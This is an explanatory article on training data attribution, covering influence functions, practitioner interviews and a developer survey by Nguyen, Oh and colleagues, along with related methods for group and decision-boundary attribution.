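# Seong Joon Oh and Elisa Nguyen on user-focused training data attribution

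## What training data attribution is and why the authors want to start from users

Training data attribution (TDA) explains a machine learning model's behaviour by identifying the training examples that influenced it. Consider a spam filter that learns from thousands of emails people have marked as spam or legitimate. If the filter rejects a genuine invoice, TDA identifies the training emails that led to the mistake, perhaps a few invoices that somebody marked as spam by accident. TDA is part of explainable AI, which aims to make AI systems understandable to people. Feature attribution, a better-known approach in the same field, explains a prediction by scoring parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a table. It would highlight suspicious words in the invoice but would not examine the training data.

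Most research on TDA concerns how to compute it quickly and accurately. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) object that hardly anyone has asked what people would use it for. They want researchers to find out what users need first, then choose which attribution problems to work on based on those needs. They began by interviewing 10 practitioners and surveying 31 model developers, the people who build, train or repair models.

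Seong Joon Oh, the paper's last author, has led the Scalable Trustworthy AI research group since 2022, first at the University of Tübingen in Germany and from 2026 at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea. Elisa Nguyen, the first author, is his doctoral student, and her thesis is tentatively titled "Towards human-centered data attribution". Before starting her doctorate, she managed IT projects at Airbus and took a master's degree in interaction technology.

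### The score and how researchers estimate it

Researchers usually define attribution by comparing two versions of the same model, one trained on all the data and one retrained with a single training example left out. The yardstick is the loss, a number measuring how wrong a model's prediction is (lower is better). Write $z_{\text{train}}$ for the training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ for the test example whose prediction needs explaining, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attribution score is then

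$$\tau(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_{\setminus z_{\text{train}}}) - L(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta),$$

the loss on the test example after retraining without the training example, minus the loss before. This is the leave-one-out effect.

A simple example shows what the sign of the score means. Suppose a clinic has recorded 100 waiting times, and its model predicts the same wait for every patient. If the loss is half the squared error, the trained model predicts the average of the records, say 5 minutes. A new patient waits 4 minutes, so the loss on this test example is ½ × (5 − 4)² = 0.5. One of the records is 15 minutes, perhaps a typing error. Without that record, the average drops to about 4.90 and the loss to about 0.404, which gives a score of 0.404 − 0.5 = −0.096. The negative score means the record is harmful, because the model does better on this patient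 without it. Removing a 3-minute record instead raises the average to about 5.02 and the loss to about 0.520, so the score is +0.020 and that record is useful. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) interpret the sign the same way in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which Nguyen and Oh co-wrote. The sign depends on the test example, though, and the 15-minute record would be useful for a patient who waits 12 minutes.

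Anyone could do this for the clinic with a pocket calculator, but it is impractical for a neural network. Finding the most influential of *n* training examples takes one ordinary training run and then *n* more, each leaving out a different example. With a million examples and an hour per run, that comes to about 114 years of computing.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. An influence function is a formula that estimates the leave-one-out effect from gradients. The trick is to treat removal as the end of a sliding scale. Give the training example a small extra weight ε in the training objective (this is upweighting). Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the example's share of the average loss, which amounts to deleting it. Calculus then gives the rate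 at which the trained parameters move as ε leaves zero, and from there the rate at which the test loss moves. Multiplying that rate by −1/*n* gives the estimate for removal:

$$\tau(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}}; \theta).$$

The two ∇ terms are gradients, which list how fast the loss on each example changes as each parameter changes. $H_\theta$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is shallow, moving the parameters has little effect on the average loss, so a single example can shift them a long way. If the two gradients point in similar directions after the Hessian corrects for this, then fitting the training example also helped the test example, and the score is positive.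 In the clinic example, the Hessian is 1, the test gradient is 5 − 4 = 1 and the gradient for the 15-minute record is 5 − 15 = −10. The estimate, which requires no retraining, is −0.100, against a true value of −0.096.

The remaining computational difficulty is the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters and has to be inverted. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once, then reusing that product for every training example. Their derivation also assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters and that training has found it, neither of which normally holds for deep networks. They still tried the method on a small image-recognition network, with only 2,616 parameters, that had not finished converging, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.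 In larger and less tidy settings, estimation error is not the only problem. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that randomness in training often swamps the true effect of a single example.

### The case for asking users first

Nguyen and colleagues start from the premise that an explanation means something only to an audience. A list of influential training examples may be correct and still not help a nurse decide whether to believe a prediction. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, had complained that most researchers in the area relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. The premise is hard to dispute, but it does not imply that a method fails if it serves only scientists who study how networks learn, since they are an audience too.

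Feature attribution for deep networks began in 2013 with pictures that highlighted the pixels a network's output was most sensitive to. The evidence that these pictures explained anything was 15 examples for readers to look at. Later methods satisfied formal axioms or worked on any model. Researchers began to ask systematically whether the explanations did their job only around 2017, and work centred on users came after that. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a bottom-up path, from methods to metrics to users.

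The late questioning found real problems. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. A sound explanation should change when the model does, but Guided Backpropagation, a method whose crisp images had impressed people, kept producing much the same picture, with the object's edges intact. It was working more or less as an edge detector. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, from the documentation of the Quanda software toolkit, similarly reports that critics found feature attribution unreliable and hard to understand, and that some researchers moved on to other approaches, eventually including TDA.

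Nguyen and colleagues think TDA is now on the same path. After Koh and Liang's paper, researchers spent 2020 and 2021 giving up some precision for speed, and once large language models took off, they worked on scaling the calculation to models with billions of parameters. All of this reduced the computation needed for one formula. Nguyen and colleagues call the underlying habit solutionism, meaning that a field builds technical solutions before establishing what problem users have. They take the term from earlier critics of explainable AI and cautiously write of "hints" of solutionism. They support the charge with citations but don't systematically count the literature. Later work fits the description. For example, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the theory, recent advances in handling the inverse Hessian, and how well the method finds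 wrong labels.

The authors conclude that user needs should set the tasks. This matters because the formula already contains several decisions. It measures the effect of deleting an example, measures that effect in loss, and deals with one training example at a time. A developer who plans to correct a label or collect more photographs of a rare species wants to know how that change would affect the model. The effect of a deletion may be a poor guide to this, and estimating it faster doesn't help.

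A different user can lead to a different task. In *DataDignity*, Microsoft researchers start with an auditor who has a language model's answer and wants to know which source document most likely supports it. They define the task as ranking candidate documents by how well they support the answer, and don't mention removal or retraining.

### Objections

Many methods are developed before they have users, and TDA is arguably one of them. Nguyen and colleagues list detecting wrong labels, reducing bias, and addressing questions of copyright and memorisation among its applications. Koh and Liang demonstrated some of these uses from the start. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They first removed 20 children from the training data, so that 3 of the 4 children left had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the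 test set. Inspecting the model's parameters did not reveal the cause, but influence scores did. For a child the model got wrong, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential training examples. In another experiment, they flipped a tenth of the labels in a spam dataset and found that checking emails in order of influence repaired the data faster than checking them at random or by highest loss.

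The authors reply that such applications still do not come from user needs. That argument is weak on its own, because a developer with mislabelled data has a problem whether or not anyone has interviewed her, but they have better evidence. Koh and Liang planted the faults they then found, so their experiments show that the method can locate a known kind of error, not that anyone with a messy dataset would use it. Six years later, despite good demonstrations, none of the practitioners Nguyen and colleagues interviewed was familiar with TDA.

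The history of feature attribution also supports the authors' argument less clearly than they suggest. The test that exposed Guided Backpropagation was a formal check on whether explanations depended on the model, and it involved no users. One could conclude simply that methods should be tested earlier and more rigorously. Within TDA, too, Koh and Liang closed their paper by asking how a whole subpopulation of patients affects a model, and other researchers then developed group attribution, which measures the joint effect of several training examples. They did so for technical reasons, years before the developers in the survey asked for groups.

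Another difficulty is that people who have never heard of TDA can hardly say which version of it they would like, and their first guess may be wrong. The authors therefore use needfinding, a design research method that studies people's work to uncover needs they may not state themselves. The interviewers asked about jobs, daily workflow and the role of training data in it, as well as about explanations. The later survey let developers try out options in a mock-up of a debugging tool.

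This deals with much of the problem, but the researchers still have to infer what people need from descriptions of their work, and that inference stays provisional until people use a real tool on their own models. The results also depend on who takes part. The interviewees worked in health care, human resources, telecommunications, autonomous vehicles and computer vision. An author who suspects that a company trained on her novels also has a use for attribution, but interviews with people in these fields would not reveal it.

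A less strict ordering may therefore be easier to defend. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020), which gave the user-centred branch of the field its name, describes technical advances and the understanding of users as evolving together, each informing the other. Nguyen's own work looks more like this than like a purely top-down programme. Nguyen also co-wrote a NeurIPS 2025 paper on computing the inverse-Hessian step more accurately, the sort of research that the 2024 paper says gets most of the attention. The two papers are compatible, since users can't act on scores that are wrong, and reliability was among the things the surveyed developers asked for. But Nguyen's continued technical work suggests reading the 2024 paper as a complaint about balance. Nguyen and Oh have the advantage that TDA is young enough to change direction easily.

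The user research goes back to 2023, when Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues used a workshop paper, *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, to urge the field to pay attention to usefulness. The longer paper followed as a preprint, whose first version is dated 25 September 2024. Nguyen and colleagues revised it in October 2025 and gave it a new abstract. Nguyen's CV still listed it as a preprint in April 2026. The participant numbers and results quoted from it come from the first version.

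## What practitioners said in the interviews

Both papers draw on the same ten interviews, which took place between June and September 2023. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to interview people who work with machine learning outside research, in fields that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care, employment and critical infrastructure. They expected explanations to matter most where regulation is coming. Such people are hard to recruit, so they approached people in their own network. Six of the interviewees were model developers, three in health care and one each in autonomous vehicles, telecommunications and computer vision. The other four were system users, who use a finished model at work but do not build it. Two worked in human resources and two, including a doctor, in health care.

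The recruitment rule on high-risk work applied to a participant's field, not to the model they used or built. One of the human resources workers, who had a month's experience with machine learning, used a chatbot to look things up and improve their written English. The computer vision developer built models that monitor animal populations. Neither is an obviously high-risk use, so the interviews are weaker evidence about high-risk systems than one might expect from the rule.

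Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Two researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes without a preset list. They worked through the first transcript together and five more separately, merged their themes, and used the merged set for the rest. Their final agreement on which participants belonged under which theme was 80.3%, up from 77.3% midway. These figures are not corrected for agreement that would occur by chance.

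### Developers and their data

The developers mostly used standard models. One who worked on pharmaceutical studies said that you are unlikely to beat the existing algorithm for an established problem, so "[what] drives your model is your data". All six spent much of their time curating data and traced most bugs to it. Five had struggled with missing entries or labels. Developers also described wrong labels, outdated records, dates that software had read as whole numbers, and real-world data that had drifted from the training data. Two said they check the data before the model when something goes wrong.

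Practitioners often addressed problems by adding data. The developer in autonomous vehicles described collecting more as a common way to overcome a model's shortcomings, but the leave-one-out score can't be used to identify examples that nobody has collected yet.

Two other remarks suggest that developers may need more than a list of influential examples to repair a model. The telecommunications developer could not judge alone whether a model was right, saying "business have to tell me". A record that looks odd to a developer may look normal to someone who knows the product, so the two may need to use a debugging tool together. The developer in autonomous vehicles pointed out that training the same model on the same data several times can give different results. This makes it hard to tell whether a fix worked or the last training run was lucky.

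Only three of the developers regularly used explanation tools, all of them ready-made feature attribution tools such as the SHAP software library. They used them for debugging and for some less expected purposes. The telecommunications developer built models mainly to learn which factors cause product faults, and the pharmaceutical developer showed explanations to customers who would not be convinced by high accuracy alone. Both added that explanations are of little use for these purposes until the model performs well.

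TDA was new to everyone interviewed. When the interviewers described it, most reacted favourably, and one developer thought it could save time in finding faulty data. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people can approve of an idea in an interview without committing to anything.

Participants also disagreed about which training examples they would want to see. Some wanted faulty ones or outliers, and others wanted examples similar to the case in front of them. One health care developer wanted to see examples near the decision boundary, where the model gives two answers nearly equal scores, and also those it is confident about, because they show what it has learned. The pharmaceutical developer doubted that any single example would be informative in a large dataset and preferred to look at a whole collection.

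### What the system users wanted

The two human resources workers did not know what data their chatbots had been trained on, and thought it hardly mattered because they couldn't change the data. The doctor was curious about training data but called looking into it "a luxury", and thought any back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic" in a working day.

System users worried more about knowing when to trust the model. One of the human resources workers used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar subjects and so could not judge its answers. The doctor had seen heatmaps on radiology images that highlighted the lower lungs next to a diagnosis of atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). These left the doctor wondering why the diagnosis was not pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

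Training examples might help with both problems. The doctor would have liked to see similar cases from the training data to help decide how far to trust a prediction. The chatbot users were interested in examples that added information to an answer or taught them to ask better questions. Nguyen's workshop paper discusses these wishes at some length and concludes that system users are open to explanations based on training data, though they don't necessarily prioritize them. The longer paper concludes instead, from the same transcripts, that training data is "generally not interesting to system users" and that TDA suits them less well, though it still mentions trust as a possible use.

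### Are developers the right audience?

Nguyen and colleagues treat developers as the main audience and debugging as the main use. This focus makes sense regardless of how many people they interviewed, because developers can act on a list of influential examples by deleting, correcting or adding training data. An employee whose company bought a chatbot can't change its training data.

The interviews are much weaker evidence that other people have little use for attribution. The point about time pressure comes from one doctor. The two people in human resources who showed little interest were using chatbots for fairly minor tasks. Their lack of interest may also partly reflect how their employers obtained the software, since the workshop paper notes that purchased systems often have no channel for feedback. Training data might seem less of a luxury if the doctor could flag a bad training case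 and have somebody fix it.

The interview guide also leaned towards developers, marking the question about which training data matter when a model behaves unexpectedly as relevant to them. Even so, developers and system users overlap in the results. The fourth system user, who worked in health care with a clustering tool and a chatbot, is grouped with the developers under data quality problems and also wanted to find faulty examples.

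A larger gap is that the interviews included no one subject to a model's decision, such as a rejected job applicant or a patient. These people neither build nor operate the model, and they may have quite different reasons for asking about its training data, such as contesting a decision.

Anik and Bunt (2021), at the University of Manitoba, had already asked people without machine learning experience about training data, and got a more positive response. For *Data-Centric Explanations*, they designed explanations that use questions and answers to describe a whole dataset, including how it was collected, which groups of people it covers, what it is suitable for and what is wrong with it. They adapted these from datasheets, a standard form of documentation for people who use datasets to build models. After trying an early version on 17 people, they ran a study with 27 others: 10 beginners,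 8 people with a technical background but no machine learning experience, and 9 with some training in machine learning.

Each participant considered four imaginary systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applications and identified speakers. The explanations for the first two contained warning signs such as small samples and badly unbalanced demographics, while the data for the other two looked reasonably balanced. Participants rated each system and were then interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes.

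Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more, with a median score of 31 against 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42. They also rated those systems as fairer, at 22.5 against 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Both differences were statistically significant, but expertise did not significantly affect any of the ratings. Eighteen participants found the demographic information the most influential part. One imagined being a rejected applicant from India who discovers that Indians make up 1% of the data. That perspective is much closer to that of the people missing from the TDA interviews.

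The results may conflict less with the TDA interviews than they seem to. All 27 participants wanted explanations for high-stakes systems, but 22 thought them unnecessary for low-stakes ones such as video recommendations. A chatbot that tidies up someone's English is probably low-stakes too. Participants also had more time than the doctor, spending about 31 minutes on average reading the four explanations and answering the questionnaires.

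Anik and Bunt also found that four of the nine experts expected the explanations to be more useful to people with machine learning expertise. None of the other participants shared this worry, and almost all of them found the explanations easy to follow. In a position paper of the same year, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) conclude that end users can understand such information and are interested in it. Researchers who assume otherwise could be making the same mistake as those four experts.

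The study is limited by its hypothetical systems, its reliance on self-reports, and its lack of a comparison group without explanations. Five participants said that the presence of an explanation was enough to raise their trust. This is worrying because a company could gain trust by publishing a datasheet for a bad dataset. Anik and Bunt (2023) acknowledge in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* that such explanations can do harm as well as good.

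Anik and Bunt's later studies look more closely at what people do with the information. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), 39 people used dataset explanations to criticise an automated hiring system. Some read a narrative and others read questions and answers, and the format affected how accurate their criticisms were and what they emphasised. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), which had 32 participants, found that people preferred detailed explanations although these took more mental effort. Detail also increased how much they trusted the system and how well they felt they understood it. Hiding the detail until people asked for it did not reduce the effort.

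The interviews count against the claim that training data doesn't interest end users, but they don't show that end users want TDA, because a description of a dataset does not identify the examples behind a particular prediction. Developers are a sensible group to start with, but the interviews give little reason to focus only on them.

### From the interviews to a design space

Nguyen and colleagues next used the developers' habits to define a design space of three choices that together specify an attribution. The first is the action on the data, which can be removing it, changing its label, changing its weight or collecting more. The second is the metric for the model's behaviour, which can be the loss, the probability of the true class or the probability of the predicted class. The third is whether to consider one training example or a group. These choices give 24 combinations, including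 the leave-one-out effect, which measures how removing one example changes the loss.

The telecommunications developer had mentioned data in metres that should have been in centimetres. Suppose a model uses age and height in centimetres to predict whether a child has a growth disorder. One healthy seven-year-old in the training data is 120 cm tall, but a nurse has entered 1.2. The model has therefore seen a healthy child just over a centimetre tall, and becomes less inclined to treat shortness as a warning sign. It goes on to classify a girl of seven who is 105 cm tall as healthy, although she has a disorder. Each action asks something different about the faulty record:

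| Action | Question |
|---|---|
| Remove | What would the model predict for the girl if it had never seen the record? |
| Change the label | What would it predict if the record said "disorder" but still gave the height as 1.2? |
| Reweight | What would it predict if the record counted for more in training? |
| Collect more | What would it predict if the data included more children like her? |

Removing the record would probably help the girl, but the data would lose a real healthy child. The doctor preferred correcting medical data to deleting it because such losses matter when data are scarce. Changing the label would probably help her too, because the model would learn from an extremely short child with a disorder, but the record would then contain two errors. Giving the record more weight would make the error worse, though this could help identify the record as suspect. The developer might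 want to give extra weight to a correct but unusual record, such as that of a healthy child who really is very short. Collecting more data could outweigh the mistake without anyone finding it, unless the new records come from the same nurse.

The obvious fix, replacing 1.2 with 120, is not among the four actions. Nguyen and colleagues mention correcting units and filling in missing values when they explain why developers want to change data, but they call the action "changing the label", which covers only part of what the developers described.

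With only two possible diagnoses, the three metrics give the same information on different scales. Suppose the girl has a disorder, but the model gives her an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having the disorder. Removing the record changes these to 60% and 40%. The probability of the true class rises by 20 points, the probability of the predicted class falls by 20 points, and the usual classification loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, falls from 1.61 to 0.92. With more diagnoses, the predicted class can become less likely without the true class becoming more likely, because the model may shift towards another wrong diagnosis.

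A record's score can depend heavily on how many similar records the data contains. If everyone at the nurse's clinic entered heights in metres, there might be 200 such records. Removing one would leave 199 with the same effect on the model, so each could score close to zero even though together they cause the model's error. A developer who checked them one at a time might conclude that they were harmless.

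Two health care developers and the doctor were interested in training examples similar to the case at hand, but Nguyen and colleagues do not connect this request to any of the three choices in their design space. Perhaps they left it out because finding similar cases takes only a search, and a record can closely resemble the case without having affected the model's prediction. But the doctor suggested using similar cases to decide when to trust the model, and leaving them out makes the design space less useful to system users.

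## What model developers chose in the survey, and the tasks that follow

To find out which parts of the attribution design space developers would use, Nguyen and colleagues built a mock-up of a debugging tool and ran an online survey from June to August 2024. Through contacts who passed the link on and advertisements on X and LinkedIn, they recruited people who had built machine learning models, and paid each €25. Of the 34 who replied, three gave answers too short or nonsensical to use. Of the remaining 31, most had one to five years' experience, 18 worked in industry, and four did not work with deep networks.

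### How the survey worked

Each participant imagined working as a developer at two companies, one with an app that identifies birds and one with an app that recommends whether to approve a loan. The tool showed one mistake by the company's model, such as a bird identified as the wrong species, next to the training examples most relevant to that mistake.

Participants could choose between removing examples, changing their labels and upweighting them, so that each one counted ten times. They could measure the effect with any of the design space's three metrics and view one to ten examples. They then submitted the combination they found most useful and wrote why they thought the model had gone wrong and how they would fix it.

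That makes 90 possible settings, one of which is the leave-one-out effect (remove one example, measure the loss). The researchers left out collecting more data, the fourth action in the design space, because they could not predict what each person would want to add. They used upweighting as a rough substitute.

The models were real but not very accurate. For the bird classifier, the researchers fine-tuned a standard image network on 300 photographs of ten species, and it got 57% of the test photographs right. The credit model was a logistic regression using six facts about each applicant, such as age and loan size, and it was right 68% of the time. A model that approved everyone would do about as well, since 70% of the people in this German dataset are good risks. Some of the credit model's mistakes may therefore have been due more to its general weakness than to particular training records.

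The researchers measured the effects shown on screen by removing, relabelling or upweighting each training example in turn and retraining the model each time. They ranked the examples by how much the change helped with the mistake. For groups, they changed the whole group and retrained again. This much retraining is practical with 300 photographs but not with a large model, so participants reacted to better information than fast approximations would give.

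If the model had classified a training photograph correctly, however, the relabelling option switched the photograph's label to the next most likely species, which would usually be wrong. This can reveal how the model separates two species, but it might not have helped a developer much if they only wanted to correct a bad label.

### What developers chose

The 31 participants made 61 usable choices, 30 for birds and 31 for credit:

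| Choice | Birds | Credit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweight | 37% | 42% | 39% |
| Remove | 33% | 42% | 38% |
| Change the label | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Loss | 60% | 35% | 48% |
| Probability of the true class | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| Ten examples | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| One example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues report only one statistically significant preference, for ten examples (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). They conclude that developers want groups of examples but otherwise have diverse needs.

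They explain the diversity by developers' different beliefs about what caused the mistake. A developer who thinks the bird photographs are too alike wants to add different ones, while one who suspects wrong labels wants to remove or correct them. Participants also blamed unbalanced classes, species that look alike, and spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that don't hold in general. On this view, no single definition of attribution can suit everyone.

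This is plausible, and it fits what developers said in the interviews. But participants wrote their explanations after using the tool, so the options it offered may also have shaped their hypotheses. They also proposed some fixes that no form of TDA can assess, such as changing the network's architecture or training it for longer.

### Problems with the numbers

The tool offered at most ten examples, so the result shows only that people wanted many. Some participants also tried every option and submitted whichever improved the model most. This favours large groups, since changing ten well-chosen examples will usually help more than changing one. Upweighting has a similar advantage over removal, because removing ten of the 300 photographs takes away about 3% of the data, while making ten of them count tenfold gives them about 26% of the total weight.

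A participant could want to see ten examples without wanting group attribution. The tool picked the ten examples with the largest individual effects, which ordinary leave-one-out scores can identify, but those scores can't measure the joint effect of changing all ten. Some participants wanted a group for an overview of the mistake, which a list of individual examples might provide. Others thought the effect of a group would be more reliable than that of one example, which is a better argument for group attribution.

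The evidence for diverse needs is weaker. A small survey can easily miss a real preference, and people who guess will also spread their choices evenly. A few participants said they weren't sure they had done the task correctly. Nguyen and colleagues measured how evenly the choices were spread, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split), and counted anything above 0.5 as highly diverse. By that standard, even the choices about the number of examples were highly diverse, at 0.588, although nearly two thirds of them were the same.

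One of the reported tests also looks wrong. The percentages for birds imply that 18 people chose the loss, 9 the probability of the true class and 3 the probability of the predicted class. With no preference, one would expect about 10 for each. A plain chi-square test on these counts, which compares them with the expected ones, gives

$$\frac{(18-10)^2 + (9-10)^2 + (3-10)^2}{10} = 11.4.$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about 3 times in 1,000, but the paper reports a p-value of 1 after Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Even with nine tests (three settings, each for birds, credit and both together), the corrected p-value would be about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Anyone relying on the test should check it against the October 2025 revision.

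So developers probably did prefer the loss in the bird task, which is also the metric in the standard definition. One of them explained that it "contains information on all classes", but this is mistaken because the loss the researchers used to train this network depends only on the probability of the true class. The 27 people who chose either the loss or that probability therefore chose the same information on different scales. The credit task, like the growth disorder example, has only two classes, so all three metrics there give the same information on different scales.

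The authors acknowledge that their recruitment may have biased the sample, that the sample is small, and that a mock-up is not a real workplace. They advise readers to put more weight on the written answers than on the statistics. The survey also recorded only preferences, not whether anyone debugged a model better with attribution. A more direct test would be to plant a known fault in a model, give attribution to only half of the developers, and compare how quickly and how well the two groups repair it.

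### Five kinds of attribution

From the survey, Nguyen and colleagues derive five kinds of attribution:

| Type | Question | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Influence attribution | How would removing one training example change the loss on one test example? | 0 |
| Group influence attribution | How would removing several training examples change that loss? | 11 |
| Attributing errors | Which training examples lie behind a set of similar mistakes? | 4 |
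| Lacking data attribution | How would the model change if it had more data of some kind? | 26 |
| Decision boundary attribution | How would the model change if several training examples had different labels? | 14 |

The counts are not directly comparable. Participants could not select "attributing errors" in the tool, which displayed one mistake at a time, and the four mentions of it come mainly from their comments. The table also leaves out the 12 choices that combined removal with one of the probabilities.

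The largest number, for "lacking data", is also the hardest to interpret. Participants could only explore this option through upweighting, which they chose 24 times, and the paper doesn't explain where the other two come from. Upweighting can also be a poor guide to the effect of new data. If a bird classifier has been trained only on photographs of gulls in flight, giving those photographs ten times the weight adds no information about gulls standing on rocks. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that a language model's most influential examples so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. Still, many participants wrote that they would collect or synthesise data, so the upweighting choices aren't the only evidence of interest in missing data.

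### Groups of training examples

Oh and Nguyen ask for more research on groups that make sense to users, such as all the photographs of one species. Researchers usually estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' scores. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that this method can rank groups well but badly misjudge the size of their effects.

Suppose ten of the clinic's 100 recorded waiting times are 15 minutes, the average is still 5, and the new patient waits 4 minutes. The influence function gives each of the ten records a score of −0.1, so together they score −1. But the loss on this patient starts at only 0.5 and can't fall below zero.

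Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term for how the examples act together. For a group $S$, the estimate becomes

$$\tau(S, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_{\text{test}}\, u_S.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the test loss, $H_{\text{test}}$ is the curvature of that loss, and $u_S$ is the sum of the training examples' gradients after correction by the training Hessian. In the clinic example, $g$ and $H_{\text{test}}$ are both 1 and $u_S$ is 10 × (5 − 15) = −100. The first term is the old estimate of −1 and the second is +0.5, so the new estimate is −0.5. Actually removing the ten records changes the loss by −0.494.

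Neural networks are harder to handle than averages, but Heo and colleagues report that their estimate matched the results of actual retraining substantially better than adding up scores did, across six combinations of dataset and model. AirRep, the method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), learns to score groups of training data. Its developers train it on pairs of data subsets, ranked by how much each contributed to a model's predictions. They report that it outperforms leading gradient-based methods, including one that needs 48 times as much storage.

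Better estimates for arbitrary groups don't tell a developer which groups to look at. *GUDA*, from 2026, comes closer to what the authors ask for, because it deals with image generators and groups that people recognise, such as an artistic style or a type of object. It briefly trains the finished model further to approximate what the model would be like without a group, instead of retraining without that group. A developer could ask how much a particular style contributed to a picture without inspecting ten images and guessing what they have in common.

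The rest of the training data also matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a strong effect in another.

### Missing data, labels and repeated errors

The formula of Heo and colleagues also works for adding data, with the sign of the first term reversed. It then gives higher scores to examples that would help on their own and lower scores to those that duplicate what is already in the group. When they used it to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Selecting by conventional influence scores did worse than selecting at random in the same setting, partly because the top-scoring examples tend to be so similar. The formula makes "lacking data" more practical, but only for someone who already has a pool of candidates, so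 it can't help the developer in autonomous vehicles decide what to film.

Their analysis also applies to decision boundaries. Two similar examples with different labels help a classifier more together than their separate scores would indicate, because it can learn from the pair where one class ends and the other begins. If the two examples share a label, they are partly redundant. A developer who wants to know why a model confuses two species might therefore learn more from contrasting pairs than from the ten highest-scoring examples.

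*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) studies the choice of action directly. It trains a small language model on 64,000 examples, selects 1,600 of them, and compares the effects of deleting them, upweighting them, or keeping their instructions but replacing the answers with refusals. Keeping the selection fixed separates the question of what to do with the examples from that of which ones matter. Rewriting also covers repairs that the survey's tool left out, such as correcting the height of 1.2.

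For repeated errors, the natural starting point is a pattern of behaviour rather than one bad answer. Some survey participants pointed out that a single mistake may be a symptom of a wider problem, which a fix for that one case could leave in place. A 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tests attribution on whole behaviours, such as a chatbot's habit of validating people's feelings. It scores 25,000 training examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour, removes the highest-scoring ones, retrains the model, and compares the result with removing examples at random. As the title indicates, the filtering worked much worse than expected. The procedure is closer to real debugging than asking whether a list of examples looks convincing, because it checks whether removing those examples solves the problem.

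### Reliability

Survey participants wanted reliability, both in scores that correctly predict the effect of a change and in repairs that don't disrupt the rest of the model. Some preferred small groups of training examples because they feared that a large change to the data would alter how the model reasons.

Recent work mostly concerns the first sense. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned language models on invented facts so that they knew which documents contained each one. Attribution methods did worse when several documents repeated a fact or when the data contained distractors. The useful evidence was usually in a small part of a document, and averaging scores over the whole document obscured it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, addresses random variation between training runs by predicting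 a range of possible outputs instead of one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view of what influenced a model.

The second sense needs a different check. A tool could report how a proposed change would affect both overall accuracy and the mistake at hand, as the survey's mock-up did. The researchers could do this easily because they had retrained the models. A tool built on fast approximations would have to estimate both effects, and an error in either estimate could lead a developer to correct the model's mistake on one bird but cause a mistake on another.

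### Tools that people can use

The authors also suggest combining TDA with feature attribution, which the telecommunications developer had raised in the interviews. If a model calls a bird a gull because of the sea behind it, feature attribution might highlight the water and TDA might find the training photographs with the same background. In *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, a separate team (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) locates the influential region within a training image. This could save a developer from guessing what matters in each photograph.

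Some of this is reaching working developers. In *LLM Attributor* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues present a Python library that interactively displays the training data behind a language model's text. It runs in computational notebooks, where many developers already write and test code. A ready-made library matters because the interviewees who used explanation tools relied on ready-made ones. The software company Seekr offers attribution for models that its customers fine-tune. According to Seekr's *training data attribution* documentation, the tool finds the most influential question-and-answer pairs and rates the influence of each as high, medium or low. It ranks single examples and does not include the choice of actions or the joint effects that Nguyen and Oh recommend.

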